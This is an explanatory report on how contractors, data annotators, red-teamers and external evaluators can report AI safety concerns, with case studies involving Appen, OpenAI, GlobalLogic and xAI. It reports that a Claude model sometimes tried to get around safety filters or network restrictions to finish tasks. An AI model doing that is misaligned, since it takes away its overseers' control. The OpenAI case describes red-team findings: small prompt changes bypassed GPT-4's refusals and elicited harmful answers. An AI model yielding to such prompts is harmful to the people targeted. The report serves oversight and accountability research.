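# How contractors, data annotators, red-teamers and external evaluators can report AI safety concerns

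## Who sees safety-relevant model behavior without being on the developer's payroll?

A company that trains a large AI model (the developer) relies on people it does not employ to label data, rate the model's answers, try to provoke it into harmful behavior, test it before release and run the data centers behind it. Some of them see unsafe behavior well before the public does. They are non-employee insiders, meaning people who see a developer's non-public models, data or decisions through their work but are not its employees.

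Unsafe behavior can be obvious, as when a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a weapon, but it can also be rare and hard to spot. When Anthropic monitored internal use of its model Claude Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions to finish a task. The model's *System Card* (2026), which sets out Anthropic's test results, reports such cases in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Few people outside a developer could find behavior that rare.

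### From raw data to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages, which overlap in practice. First, developers and data workers collect, clean and sort the raw data. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Some developers rent these chips, so a cloud company may be involved from this point on.

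Post-training makes the base model usable and takes a great deal of human labor. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge the model's outputs and the training procedure rewards the outputs they prefer. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then build it into a product, adding features such as web access and a filter for harmful content. They release it through a website or an interface that other companies can build on, and continue correcting it after release using user feedback.

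Testing happens during training as well as at the end. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. What testers can find depends heavily on which version the developer gives them. They can learn what the model is able to do from a version without safeguards, and what the public could get out of it from the release version. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Claude Opus 5 in-house, but outside testers examined it too. The company also engages workers through data-work platforms for preference ratings, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

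### Data workers and the layers above them

Data workers, who label data, write examples or rate outputs for pay, are almost certainly the largest group of outsiders. Nobody has a reliable count, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* puts the number behind the main models at "likely tens of thousands". For that report, AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company Alphabet, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. One rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, ranking the output of two versions of the search algorithm side by side. Others write sample answers, check outputs against a benchmark or give a model provocative prompts to bring out false, biased or toxic replies.

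Data workers often do not know whose model they are working on, so they cannot know whom to warn. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes job listings that give a project nickname but no final client. It cites an investigation which found that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly worked for a secret US military unit, with the vendor Appen among the suppliers. Other workers know the client. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a Kenyan worker at Sama, an outsourcing firm that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. She said that she worked entirely in Meta's software and that Meta's own system tracked her productivity down to bathroom breaks.

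The fullest public account of the vendors is Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published in March 2026 by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that researches multinational companies. Silva cites a figure from the business database Crunchbase of almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labeling. She found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each, which means many vendors serve more than one of the five. Silva used only public sources and says the list is probably incomplete, and Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. She did not trace the suppliers of OpenAI or Anthropic.

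A contracting chain can have four links. Google uses GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, to improve its AI products. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, including Digitive, which hires the workers it supplies. Two people on the same Google project can therefore have different employers and different rights to paid leave. Arends reports that other chains run through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines or through shell companies in tax havens. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have said that the vendor is the responsible employer.

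The kind of vendor matters as much as the number of layers. An outsourcing firm (also called a business process outsourcing, or BPO, firm) typically hires workers as employees, as Sama did in Nairobi. A platform such as Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, treats its workers as independent contractors who pick up tasks online and are paid per task. On such platforms, pay often depends on whether the client approves the work. Employees can complain to their employer and, in most countries, have some protection against dismissal, whereas contractors may find no more tasks available. Scale AI has reportedly settled lawsuits in which workers disputed their legal classification as contractors, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025).

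The two business models also overlap. Silva counts Appen among the outsourcing firms, yet Appen calls its workers "contributors", so the type of vendor does not establish a worker's employment status. It is also unclear how many data workers are contractors. AFP (2025), citing the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reported that most work freelance or on short contracts and have none of the protections of employees. In the US survey, only about a fifth were independent contractors (the study gives both 23% and 19%), and the rest were full-time or part-time employees. Both findings may be right, since AFP's statement is not limited to the United States. The US survey may also have drawn more people from Google's vendors than a random sample would, because AWU-CWA and TechEquity piloted it on union members and then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks.

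Vendors are themselves dependent on their clients. According to Silva, a single client can account for 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the large technology companies spread their work over several vendors and can move it. Google accounted for about 30 percent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. A vendor that could lose that much revenue has little reason to tell a developer about problems with its model.

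### Red-teamers, evaluators and government testers

A red-teamer tries to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the fault. Some of this work goes to the same platforms that supply raters. Anthropic also uses outside experts for the gravest risks, and the consultancy Accenture is to red-team Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. The platform or firm usually pays the red-teamer, while the developer decides which model and which kinds of harm to probe. Red-teamers see more harmful behavior than raters do, but because their job is to elicit it, it can be hard to tell a routine finding from an alarming one.

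External evaluators are organizations that test a model or review a developer's safety claims from outside. A prominent example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose access has grown over time. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes an early period of informal pre-release tests, for which Anthropic, OpenAI and others provided some non-public access and compute credits. For *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR's reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

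Later in the year METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It received benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviewed researchers, as the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative.

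Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with nearly the same access as its employees. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by mid-October 2026 six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They could see far more of the developer than any rater can, though customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits.

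Evaluators choose their own methods within the limits of an access agreement, the contract that lets them see a non-public model and sets what they may publish. Who should pay them is unsettled, as Anthropic acknowledges. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the firm they assess. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which ties the evaluator's business to the developer's in another way. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

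Government testers do similar work on a public salary. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) and tested its alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend). The institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These testers take their instructions from the state, but they normally need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its public release.

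### Cloud and commercial partners

Most staff at cloud companies are ordinary employees, but of a firm other than the developer. Most of the AI start-ups in SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race* rent their computing power, most often from Amazon, Oracle, Google or Microsoft. Euronews (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the developers that depend on a few large US companies for hardware, infrastructure and platforms. Cloud staff do not necessarily see what a model writes just because their employer rents out the chips. Staff at a business that builds its customer-service chatbot on a developer's model are closer to the behavior, since customers tell them when the chatbot goes wrong, but by then the model is usually on the market.

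### Reports and the people who make them

All five groups are likely to work under some form of non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which someone promises not to pass on certain information. Dias writes that data workers often have to sign one when they accept a task. Amazon recommends labeling vendors to its cloud customers and checks whether the vendors' employees sign NDAs, but Silva found no indication that it checks their working conditions.

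A reporting channel is a designated route for raising a concern with someone who has a duty to receive it. A supervisor who is merely willing to listen is not a channel. A channel is internal if a company runs it and external if an authority or an independent body does. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids punishing the person who made it. Retaliation is any harm done to a person because they reported. For someone who isn't on the developer's payroll, this can include a client ending their contract or a developer withdrawing an evaluator's access.

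Legal protection then depends largely on what the report is about. A labor complaint concerns the worker's own pay, hours or treatment, and in many countries labor law protects employees who raise such matters together. Whistleblower laws are usually built around reports of lawbreaking. A product-safety concern is about what the model does, or could do, to other people. It is the hardest of the three to fit under labor or whistleblower law, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI risk management was still largely voluntary and that only a few regimes had made parts of it a legal duty.

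A single complaint can raise more than one kind of concern. In the US survey, more than half of the workers with a set time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A rater who objects to this is complaining about working conditions and may also be giving an early warning that the model's safety ratings are unreliable. If the developer has told a regulator that trained people made those ratings, the complaint may also concern a breach of law. How the rater words the complaint can determine which law applies, if any.

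Whom the rater can send it to depends on who pays and directs the work, and here the five groups differ widely.

| Group | Who pays them | Who directs the work | What they see | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers | A vendor, staffing firm or platform | The vendor, often with the developer's instructions and software | Single prompts, outputs and rating guidelines; often not the client's name | Data preparation, post-training, checks before and after release |
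| Red-team contractors | A platform or specialist firm, sometimes the developer | The developer sets the targets | Harmful outputs and the ways to obtain them | Post-training and pre-release testing |
| External evaluators | Donors, their own firm or the developer; no settled system | Themselves, within an access agreement | From selected documents to unreleased models, internal systems and staff | Mostly before release; during training if embedded |
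| Government testers | The state | Their agency, by arrangement with the developer | The model versions and test results that the developer's access allows | Mostly before release |
| Cloud and commercial partner staff | The partner company | The partner company | Computing services, or the model's behavior in the partner's own product | From pre-training (cloud); mostly after release (other partners) |

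## Can a rater who sees one task at a time recognize a safety problem?

A rater can often tell that an answer is false or dangerous. It is much harder for her to tell how common the fault is, which product it will reach, or whether someone provoked it on purpose, because vendors and platforms split projects into small tasks and spread them over many people.

### What fragmentation hides

Data usually reach annotators with their context removed, according to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a study of participatory annotation workshops. Even raters who know the client may learn little else. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, Google's vendor. One worker knew she was working on Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries. She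 received a prompt and two sample answers, picked the answer that better fitted the guidelines and marked any violations. She said she and her colleagues had no idea where their ratings went or what they were for.

Her prompts came either from users or from a machine, and sometimes her task was to stump the model herself. The origin of a prompt matters for safety because a model that gives dangerous instructions in reply to a casual question has a worse fault than one that gives them only after long probing. A former worker on the platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks that gave workers two hours to "break" the AI and paid them nothing if they failed. A worker who does this probing knows that the harmful answer was the goal, but another worker who later rates the same answer may not know that.

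Raters also mostly can't see each other's results. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes how several annotators label the same item while the vendor looks for disagreements and retrains people whose labels deviate. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed met to settle on an answer, so they saw some of each other's work, though one worker complained that the more domineering rater tended to win. But neither rater can learn from a meeting about one disputed answer how many similar answers the rest of the team has seen.

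### Military work that the workers could not identify

The best-known early case is Project Maven, a US Defense Department program to analyze drone video with AI. In October 2017 Google, a contractor on the program, sent satellite images to the crowdwork company CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. Its workers labeled objects in the images to teach Google's software to tell buildings from trees. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed to The Intercept (2019) that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said clients could show their names but mostly stayed anonymous. A former worker said people usually got a reason for the task, such as helping machines recognize a product, but not the name of the company that would receive the data.

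After the news about Maven came out, several Google employees resigned, others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The Figure Eight executive said he was unaware of any discontent among his company's workers. That may not reflect their opinions of the project, since people who do not know they worked on a project have no reason to object to it.

In a more recent case, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, found $17 million in contracts that US military agencies had awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020 (*Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military*, Pulitzer Center, 2026). One job, worth $145,000, was for the Rivet Joint, a spy plane equipped by a secretive Air Force unit called Big Safari.

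A worker whom the Bureau calls Ismail transcribed Somali audio for Appen between 2015 and 2018, partly from a refugee camp in Kenya. The recordings were short and unconnected, such as someone in a market followed by someone talking about security in the city. The platform concealed even the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends asked each other what the work was for but never found out. Asking a superior might not have helped. Nine former managers said Appen closely guarded the details of its military projects. One of them, who ran teams of Somali workers, once felt that he was "part of a war somewhere" but could not find out more.

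The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The Bureau writes that workers "may have been" on military projects, and it could not tie Ismail's transcription to any defense contract. It found two military contracts for Somali language work but nothing to connect them with the Rivet Joint. Dias treats the unwitting military work as established, which the Bureau does not. The Bureau does establish that the workers had no way to find out whether their work was military.

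### What a rater can still see

In both cases the workers did not know what a client would do with their labels. Raters can more easily notice a fault in a model's answer, because the answer is on the screen. One evaluator for Cynet, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about an answer that recommended the herbal supplement ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The evaluator thought the answer was completely false and worried that such answers could delay medical care.

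Sometimes raters can infer a task's purpose from the material. Krystal Kauffman, now a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute, used to label aerial and satellite images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online tasks. In Kauffman (2026), *Done Data Work?*, she recalls marking cranes, whales and tortoises for a client called GeoHIVE. Several years later, the instructions changed to marking border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and single tire tracks as examples. Nobody told her where the desert was or why the client wanted this, and she stopped after a few tasks. She and other workers then traced GeoHIVE to Maxar Intelligence, a company with contracts from the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. She still does not know how anyone used her labels. Someone who joined on the day of the change would have had less reason for suspicion because they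 would not have seen the earlier wildlife tasks.

*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports that some workers refuse tasks on ethical grounds, which they can do only if they can see enough of the task to object to it. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports that workers on Outlier said they had analyzed social media profiles, some of which appeared to belong to younger users, and that many were unsure what they were helping to build.

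Raters also see the rules change. Rachael Sawyer, who has rated Google's AI products since March 2024, told the Guardian that answers once off limits had become "perfectly permissible" a year later. In April 2025 GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines, which said that repeating hate speech or sexually explicit material from the user's prompt was not a safety violation, as long as the model had not produced the material itself. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception to its rules on prohibited uses for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A rater who has both versions of the guidelines can report exactly what changed in her instructions, though she may not know why.

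But guidelines are not always clear enough to compare. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 of the 63 African data workers who answered a question about problems in their jobs named unclear expectations. Nearly all of the sample were content moderators, who screen social media posts, and most were in Kenya, so the figure may not hold for chatbot raters.

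Time limits are a more obvious obstacle. Another GlobalLogic rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words. In the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the set time was too short.

The same survey is the main source on how data workers in the United States see the risks of AI. Of the respondents, 74% were concerned about disinformation, 60% about job losses, 54% about surveillance and 47% about the use of AI to suppress free speech. These figures show that raters think about such risks, but not how many have seen a dangerous output, since someone could worry about disinformation just from reading the news. The survey had no comparison group outside the industry, and its 160 respondents, from at least 28 vendors, chose to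 take part. The union behind the survey also had a stake in the findings. The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) presents them alongside an appeal to data workers to join the union.

The 15 interviews are better evidence that raters can recognize problems, since some of the interviews describe particular answers and instructions. The Guardian's interviews also suggest that raters can do this. One rater said that those who had worked on the model weren't really surprised when Google's search summaries advised a user in 2024 to put glue on pizza. But he said so after the event, and hindsight makes a warning look clearer than it was.

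### Why the pattern needs more than one rater

A single rater can miss a fault that appears many times across a project. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 2,000 outputs, and 1,000 raters each see 100 outputs. About 50 of the 100,000 outputs they see contain the fault. The chance that a given rater never sees it is (1,999/2,000)<sup>100</sup>, or about 95.1%. About 49 raters therefore see the fault at least once, and only about one sees it twice or more.

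Each of the 49 raters has seen something odd. If one of them took her own 100 outputs as typical, she would estimate the fault rate at 1%, which is twenty times too high. The other 951 raters would have no reason to think the fault exists. Only someone who collects the reports can tell that the fault is rare but recurs.

This example assumes that raters recognize the fault whenever they see it, but in practice they will miss some cases. Dias found Brazilian workers who spent about 90 seconds on each post they checked for Meta through Appen, and who often turned to ChatGPT for help under the pressure. Distress may also dull attention, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that direct evidence about the people who rank chatbot answers is still limited. If raters recognize the fault one time in five, about ten of them notice it instead of 49. If half of those ten keep quiet,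 100,000 outputs produce five reports. Silence is a realistic worry, since 52 of the 63 workers who answered Pidoux and colleagues on this point named fear of reprisal for speaking up.

The example also assumes that the tasks are independent and that the fault is equally likely to turn up in anyone's queue. Suppose instead that the fault occurs only in answers about medicines, and the vendor sends all of those to a team of 20. The team's 2,000 outputs would then include all 50 faulty ones. About 18 of the 20 raters would see the fault, and about 14 would see it more than once. They could find the pattern by talking to each other, while the other 980 raters would find nothing however carefully they looked.

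If tasks overlap so that five raters judge every output, the 100,000 ratings cover only 20,000 outputs, about ten of them faulty. About 49 raters still see the fault on average, but their reports all concern those ten or so outputs. Anyone who pools the reports has to spot the duplicates, or the fault will look five times as common as it is.

Vendors and developers are best placed to pool information from many workers. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, describes systems that track data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time, so vendors already collect information across workers, though for another purpose. Workers also share what they know informally. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that he had about 20 online groups for people on a Microsoft task platform. Other workers felt that platforms restricted contact between them, and Appen's terms forbid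 its workers to discuss confidential information in outside groups.

Outsiders have found a pattern through such groups at least once. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) describes how a reporter read forums where workers on the platform Toloka shared tips. Individual tasks, such as drawing boxes around people in a security camera image or taking a selfie next to a printed photo of one's face, looked fairly harmless. Unusually, Toloka showed which company had ordered each task, and two were Russian firms that supplied facial recognition to Moscow's surveillance system. The workers could see those names too, but the reporter could compare many tasks and had time to research the clients.

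### What a rater's report needs to contain

Developers can object that raters lack the information to judge how serious a fault is. Severity depends on how often the fault occurs, which version of the model produced it and whether a filter would have stopped it from reaching a user. Google told the Guardian that ratings are only one of many pooled data points and do not directly affect its models. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), annotators reflected on how their social position shaped their judgments. Several pointed out what they could not know, and some gave first ratings that differed from their later reflections.

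The ginkgo answer partly supports the objection. In a 2013 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology rated ginkgo extract as probably helpful for tardive dyskinesia, so the answer the worker called completely false was at least arguable. A report would still have been useful, because a rater only has to notice something worth checking and describe it accurately. The report could have given the prompt, the answer, the date and the project, and said that a chatbot was recommending a supplement for a drug-induced disorder. A neurologist could then have judged the advice, and the developer could have looked for similar answers.

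That division of labor works best when the report goes to the developer, which knows the model version and its own test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this information never leaves the company. A regulator who receives one odd answer and a project nickname would first have to ask the vendor whose model it was. Whoever receives the reports must also sort them. If the 1,000 raters in the example wrongly flagged 1 in every 200 harmless outputs, they would raise about 500 false alarms alongside at most 50 real ones.

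Raters can recognize some safety problems without pooling their results, because a single instruction reveals them. In December 2024 Google told contractors working on Gemini that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise, even on health. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater on the US West Coast said that he got several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle, including one on astrophysics. He doesn't need to see anyone else's results to know that an unqualified person checked those answers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly argues that the push to verify the training-data disclosures some laws require may have to come from people such as data workers, who know when the published account is wrong.

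## What happened when outside raters and testers raised concerns in public?

Raters and testers have taken concerns about AI models to the press, lawmakers or a company's board in at least four known cases since 2022. Two involve vendors that supplied raters to Google, and the others involve OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Someone lost work or access in three of the cases, but the reason is fairly clear in only one.

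### Ed Stackhouse's letter to the Senate

Ed Stackhouse had been rating Google's products for about ten years when his employer, the vendor Appen, began giving raters answers from Google's chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini). He thought raters had too little time to check them. Stackhouse (2023), in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, described getting two or three minutes for tasks that took ten minutes to verify. Fortune (2023) quotes a larger gap, two minutes for a task that needed 15. Stackhouse also said that an automated system could lock out raters who worked too slowly or handed back too many tasks, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks.

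Other evidence supports him on the time limits. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reports that internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The raters' instructions included an example about the right dose of a blood pressure drug. In Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, another rater compared the job to fitting three hours of research into a 60-second task. Google disputed that AI flagged workers for exceeding time targets.

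The raters had first approached Google about pay. According to Michigan Public (2023), they began organizing in 2022 with the help of the Alphabet Workers Union, which published an open letter to the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan that May. Alba reports that their only direct way to raise a concern about the model with Google was a comment box on each task. This barely counted as a reporting channel, because raters could not tell whether anyone had to read the comments.

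On 15 May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to the two senators leading a hearing on AI, warning that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. On 31 May Appen dismissed him and five other raters, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). Appen cited "business conditions", but the workers doubted this because Appen had just offered them bonuses for working longer hours. Google said it was not the workers' employer and that the dispute was between them and Appen.

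On 14 June the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces employees' right to organize. The charges named both Google and Appen as employers, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023). Nine days after the filing, before the board had ruled, Appen told the six that they would get their jobs back, with back pay. The board's docket, NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), lists the case as open and shows only the original charge.

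The dismissals came 16 days after the letter, but nobody has established that the letter caused them. The six workers had also spent about a year campaigning over pay and conditions. They claimed that Appen had fired them for organizing, which they said included Stackhouse's letter. Labor law could protect his safety warning only because it was also a complaint about working conditions.

Stackhouse's letter got some attention in Congress. In September 2023 eight members wrote to nine AI companies about the treatment of data workers. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2023), cites a union post from the day after Stackhouse's letter to support the point that raters may have little time to assess an answer's safety. The members asked whether each company gave workers enough time per task to be accurate, and whether workers could reach a human with questions. They requested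 answers by 11 October but did not issue a subpoena, according to the Office of Representative Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023).

It is still unclear whether rushed rating made Bard more dangerous. Google told Bloomberg that ratings do not directly affect the model's output and that some raters were judging tone rather than accuracy. Testing Stackhouse's claim would require comparing models trained on rushed and unrushed ratings, which only Google could easily do.

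The reinstated raters' jobs were soon at risk again. In January 2024, Google told Appen that it would end all their contracts on 19 March. Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) reported that at least 2,000 workers were affected. The rating firm RaterLabs alone announced 3,657 layoffs after losing its Google work, according to Roberts's *WA impact small as Kirkland firm RaterLabs slashes thousands of remote jobs*. There is no evidence that Google ended the contracts because of the raters' complaints.

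### Nathan Labenz and the OpenAI board

Nathan Labenz was an OpenAI customer whose company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI. In August 2022, OpenAI gave Waymark early access to the model it later released as GPT-4. Labenz asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI let him join its red team, where he worked without pay. According to Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the team had about 30 members, only half of them active, and he spent 80 hours a week on it for two months.

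OpenAI had trained the first version he tested to be helpful but had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named possible targets. A later version was supposed to refuse unsafe requests. It turned down a plain question about how to kill as many people as possible, but very simple changes to the prompt got around the refusal. OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce this, so he sent them screenshots.

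Labenz first raised the matter internally, asking the staff who ran the red team whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing the model and how it planned to control more powerful ones. They said they could not discuss this. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalls telling them that he would have to take the matter to someone above them. They neither approved nor told him not to. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to go to OpenAI's board rather than outside the company.

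The board member Labenz spoke to had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. Labenz urged the board member to try it and to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls were keeping pace with its models. A fellow red-teamer he had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. The red-team staff then removed Labenz from the program, saying he had been talking to people outside the company. The board member wrote to him that the team had accused him of "indiscretions" and that the board member would pursue the matter internally.

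This is Labenz's account, including what he says OpenAI told him. If it is accurate, OpenAI removed him for sharing information, so disclosure is much more clearly linked to loss of access than in Stackhouse's case. But Labenz had also talked to friends who had no role at the company, so his account doesn't show that OpenAI punished him for going to the board.

His concern proved partly right. He had considered GPT-4 safe enough to release but feared that OpenAI's controls would fall behind its next models. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched a few weeks later, used a less capable model with safeguards that were much harder to get around than those he had tested. He concluded that OpenAI was more serious about safety than he had feared. But one prompt he had reported, which told the model to trick someone into revealing personal information, kept working on GPT-4 for about a year. A version from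 November 2023 refused his original wording but still complied with a subtler one.

Labenz could test the model, but he had to guess at OpenAI's plans because nobody would tell him. A short confidential briefing might have removed some of his alarm. He later warned OpenAI that keeping red-teamers uninformed made it more likely that one would go public. By his account, OpenAI replied that it had learned from the first round and would do some things differently.

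Labenz got that reply in private, and he told the full story publicly only in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He waited partly because he did not want to damage Waymark's relationship with OpenAI, which still featured the company on its website. He doubts that his warning led to the dismissal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, noted that nearly everyone involved denied that a specific safety dispute caused it.

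### GlobalLogic's raters and the Guardian

In September 2025, raters at GlobalLogic, a Google vendor, described shorter time limits and looser guidelines on hate speech to the Guardian. Half a dozen people who had worked at GlobalLogic had already told The Christian Science Monitor that their experience there was disheartening.

It is unclear whom the raters told first about the guidelines, or whether GlobalLogic had a channel for such concerns. The raters could once talk to each other in the company's social channels, but according to HR Grapevine (2025), workers alleged that the company banned this after a group of raters joined the union. Ricardo Levario, a senior rater, said GlobalLogic fired him days after he filed a whistleblower complaint.

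The timing of Levario's dismissal also suggests retaliation but does not prove it. He had kept using the forums, and The Nation (2025) describes him as one of the most prominent union organizers at GlobalLogic, so the company could have had several motives. It is also unclear whether his complaint concerned the model's safety. The dismissal came in February 2025, about seven months before the Guardian's article, so it cannot have been a response to it. Also in February, the labor board received a complaint that GlobalLogic's parent, Hitachi, had illegally stopped raters from discussing pay and had fired one of them, Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*.

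Google again replied that the vendor and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions. Google's statement that its hate speech policies had not changed may be true even if the raters are right, because a company can keep its policy for users while changing what it asks raters to mark as a violation. The raters' account is good evidence that their instructions changed, but it does not show that Gemini became more dangerous as a result. Neither Google nor GlobalLogic is known to have reversed the changes after the article.

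The labor board was also a weaker option than it had been for Stackhouse. The Nation wrote in May 2025 that Levario and others who had filed complaints had little legal recourse because President Trump had incapacitated the board.

### xAI's tutors and Grok

In September 2025 Business Insider published an investigation into xAI's tutors, the people who train its chatbot Grok. Grok had a "spicy" setting for images and video and an "unhinged" chat mode. Some tutors said they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy* reports that 12 of more than 30 current and former workers had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for abuse material. The 12 may include workers who saw explicit material but no illegal images.

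These tutors may not have been outsiders. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025) calls the interviewees current and former xAI employees, which would make their relationship with the developer more direct than that of Stackhouse or the GlobalLogic raters. Their case is still a useful comparison because they did similar work. It is unclear whether they reported the material inside xAI before speaking to the press, and no dismissal is known to have followed the article.

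Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company that does not draw a hard line against unpleasant content has to deal with more gray areas. Within months, there was public evidence of a failure to draw that line. In early January 2026, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that xAI had said nothing for days about sexualized images of minors made with Grok. Grok had generated a widely shared "apology" at a user's request, so the apology was not an admission by xAI.

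Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for children, provided better evidence. It found that people had been using Grok's account on the social network X to make sexually explicit fakes of real people since summer 2025, and that some of the images were illegal abuse material. The problem therefore already existed when the tutors spoke to Business Insider.

After the images spread, French ministers referred X to an investigative agency over possible breaches of EU law, and India's IT ministry gave xAI 72 hours to explain how it would stop obscene images, according to Fox News. In September 2026, a survivor of child abuse sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to make new ones, according to OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). No court has yet confirmed her claim.

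### What made a difference

| Case | Internal route tried first | Loss of work or access | Did the concern prove right? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackhouse and five other Appen raters | Union letter to Google about pay; only a comment box for concerns about the model | Appen dismissed all six 16 days after the letter; cause not established | Time limits well supported; effect on Bard untested | Jobs and back pay restored after a labor board charge |
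| Labenz, OpenAI red-teamer | Red-team staff, then a board member | OpenAI removed him, by his account for talking to outsiders | Partly: weak safeguards in the test versions, but better ones at ChatGPT's launch | OpenAI told him it would do some things differently |
| GlobalLogic raters | Unclear | One organizer dismissed months before the article; cause not established | Instructions changed; effect on Gemini unknown | No known change to the instructions |
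| xAI tutors | Unclear | None known | Yes, on Grok's ability to produce abuse material | Government action after the images became public |

Going to a formal body seems to have brought a quick result only for the Appen raters, and even there the effect of the charge is hard to separate from the effect of the publicity around it. Appen gave in before the labor board had decided anything. Michelle Curtis, one of the six raters, said she would not have got her job back if she had acted alone. The union had also won reinstatement and compensation for Shannon Wait, a Google data center worker whom the staffing firm Modis had fired after she spoke out about working conditions. This makes it more plausible that the charge mattered.

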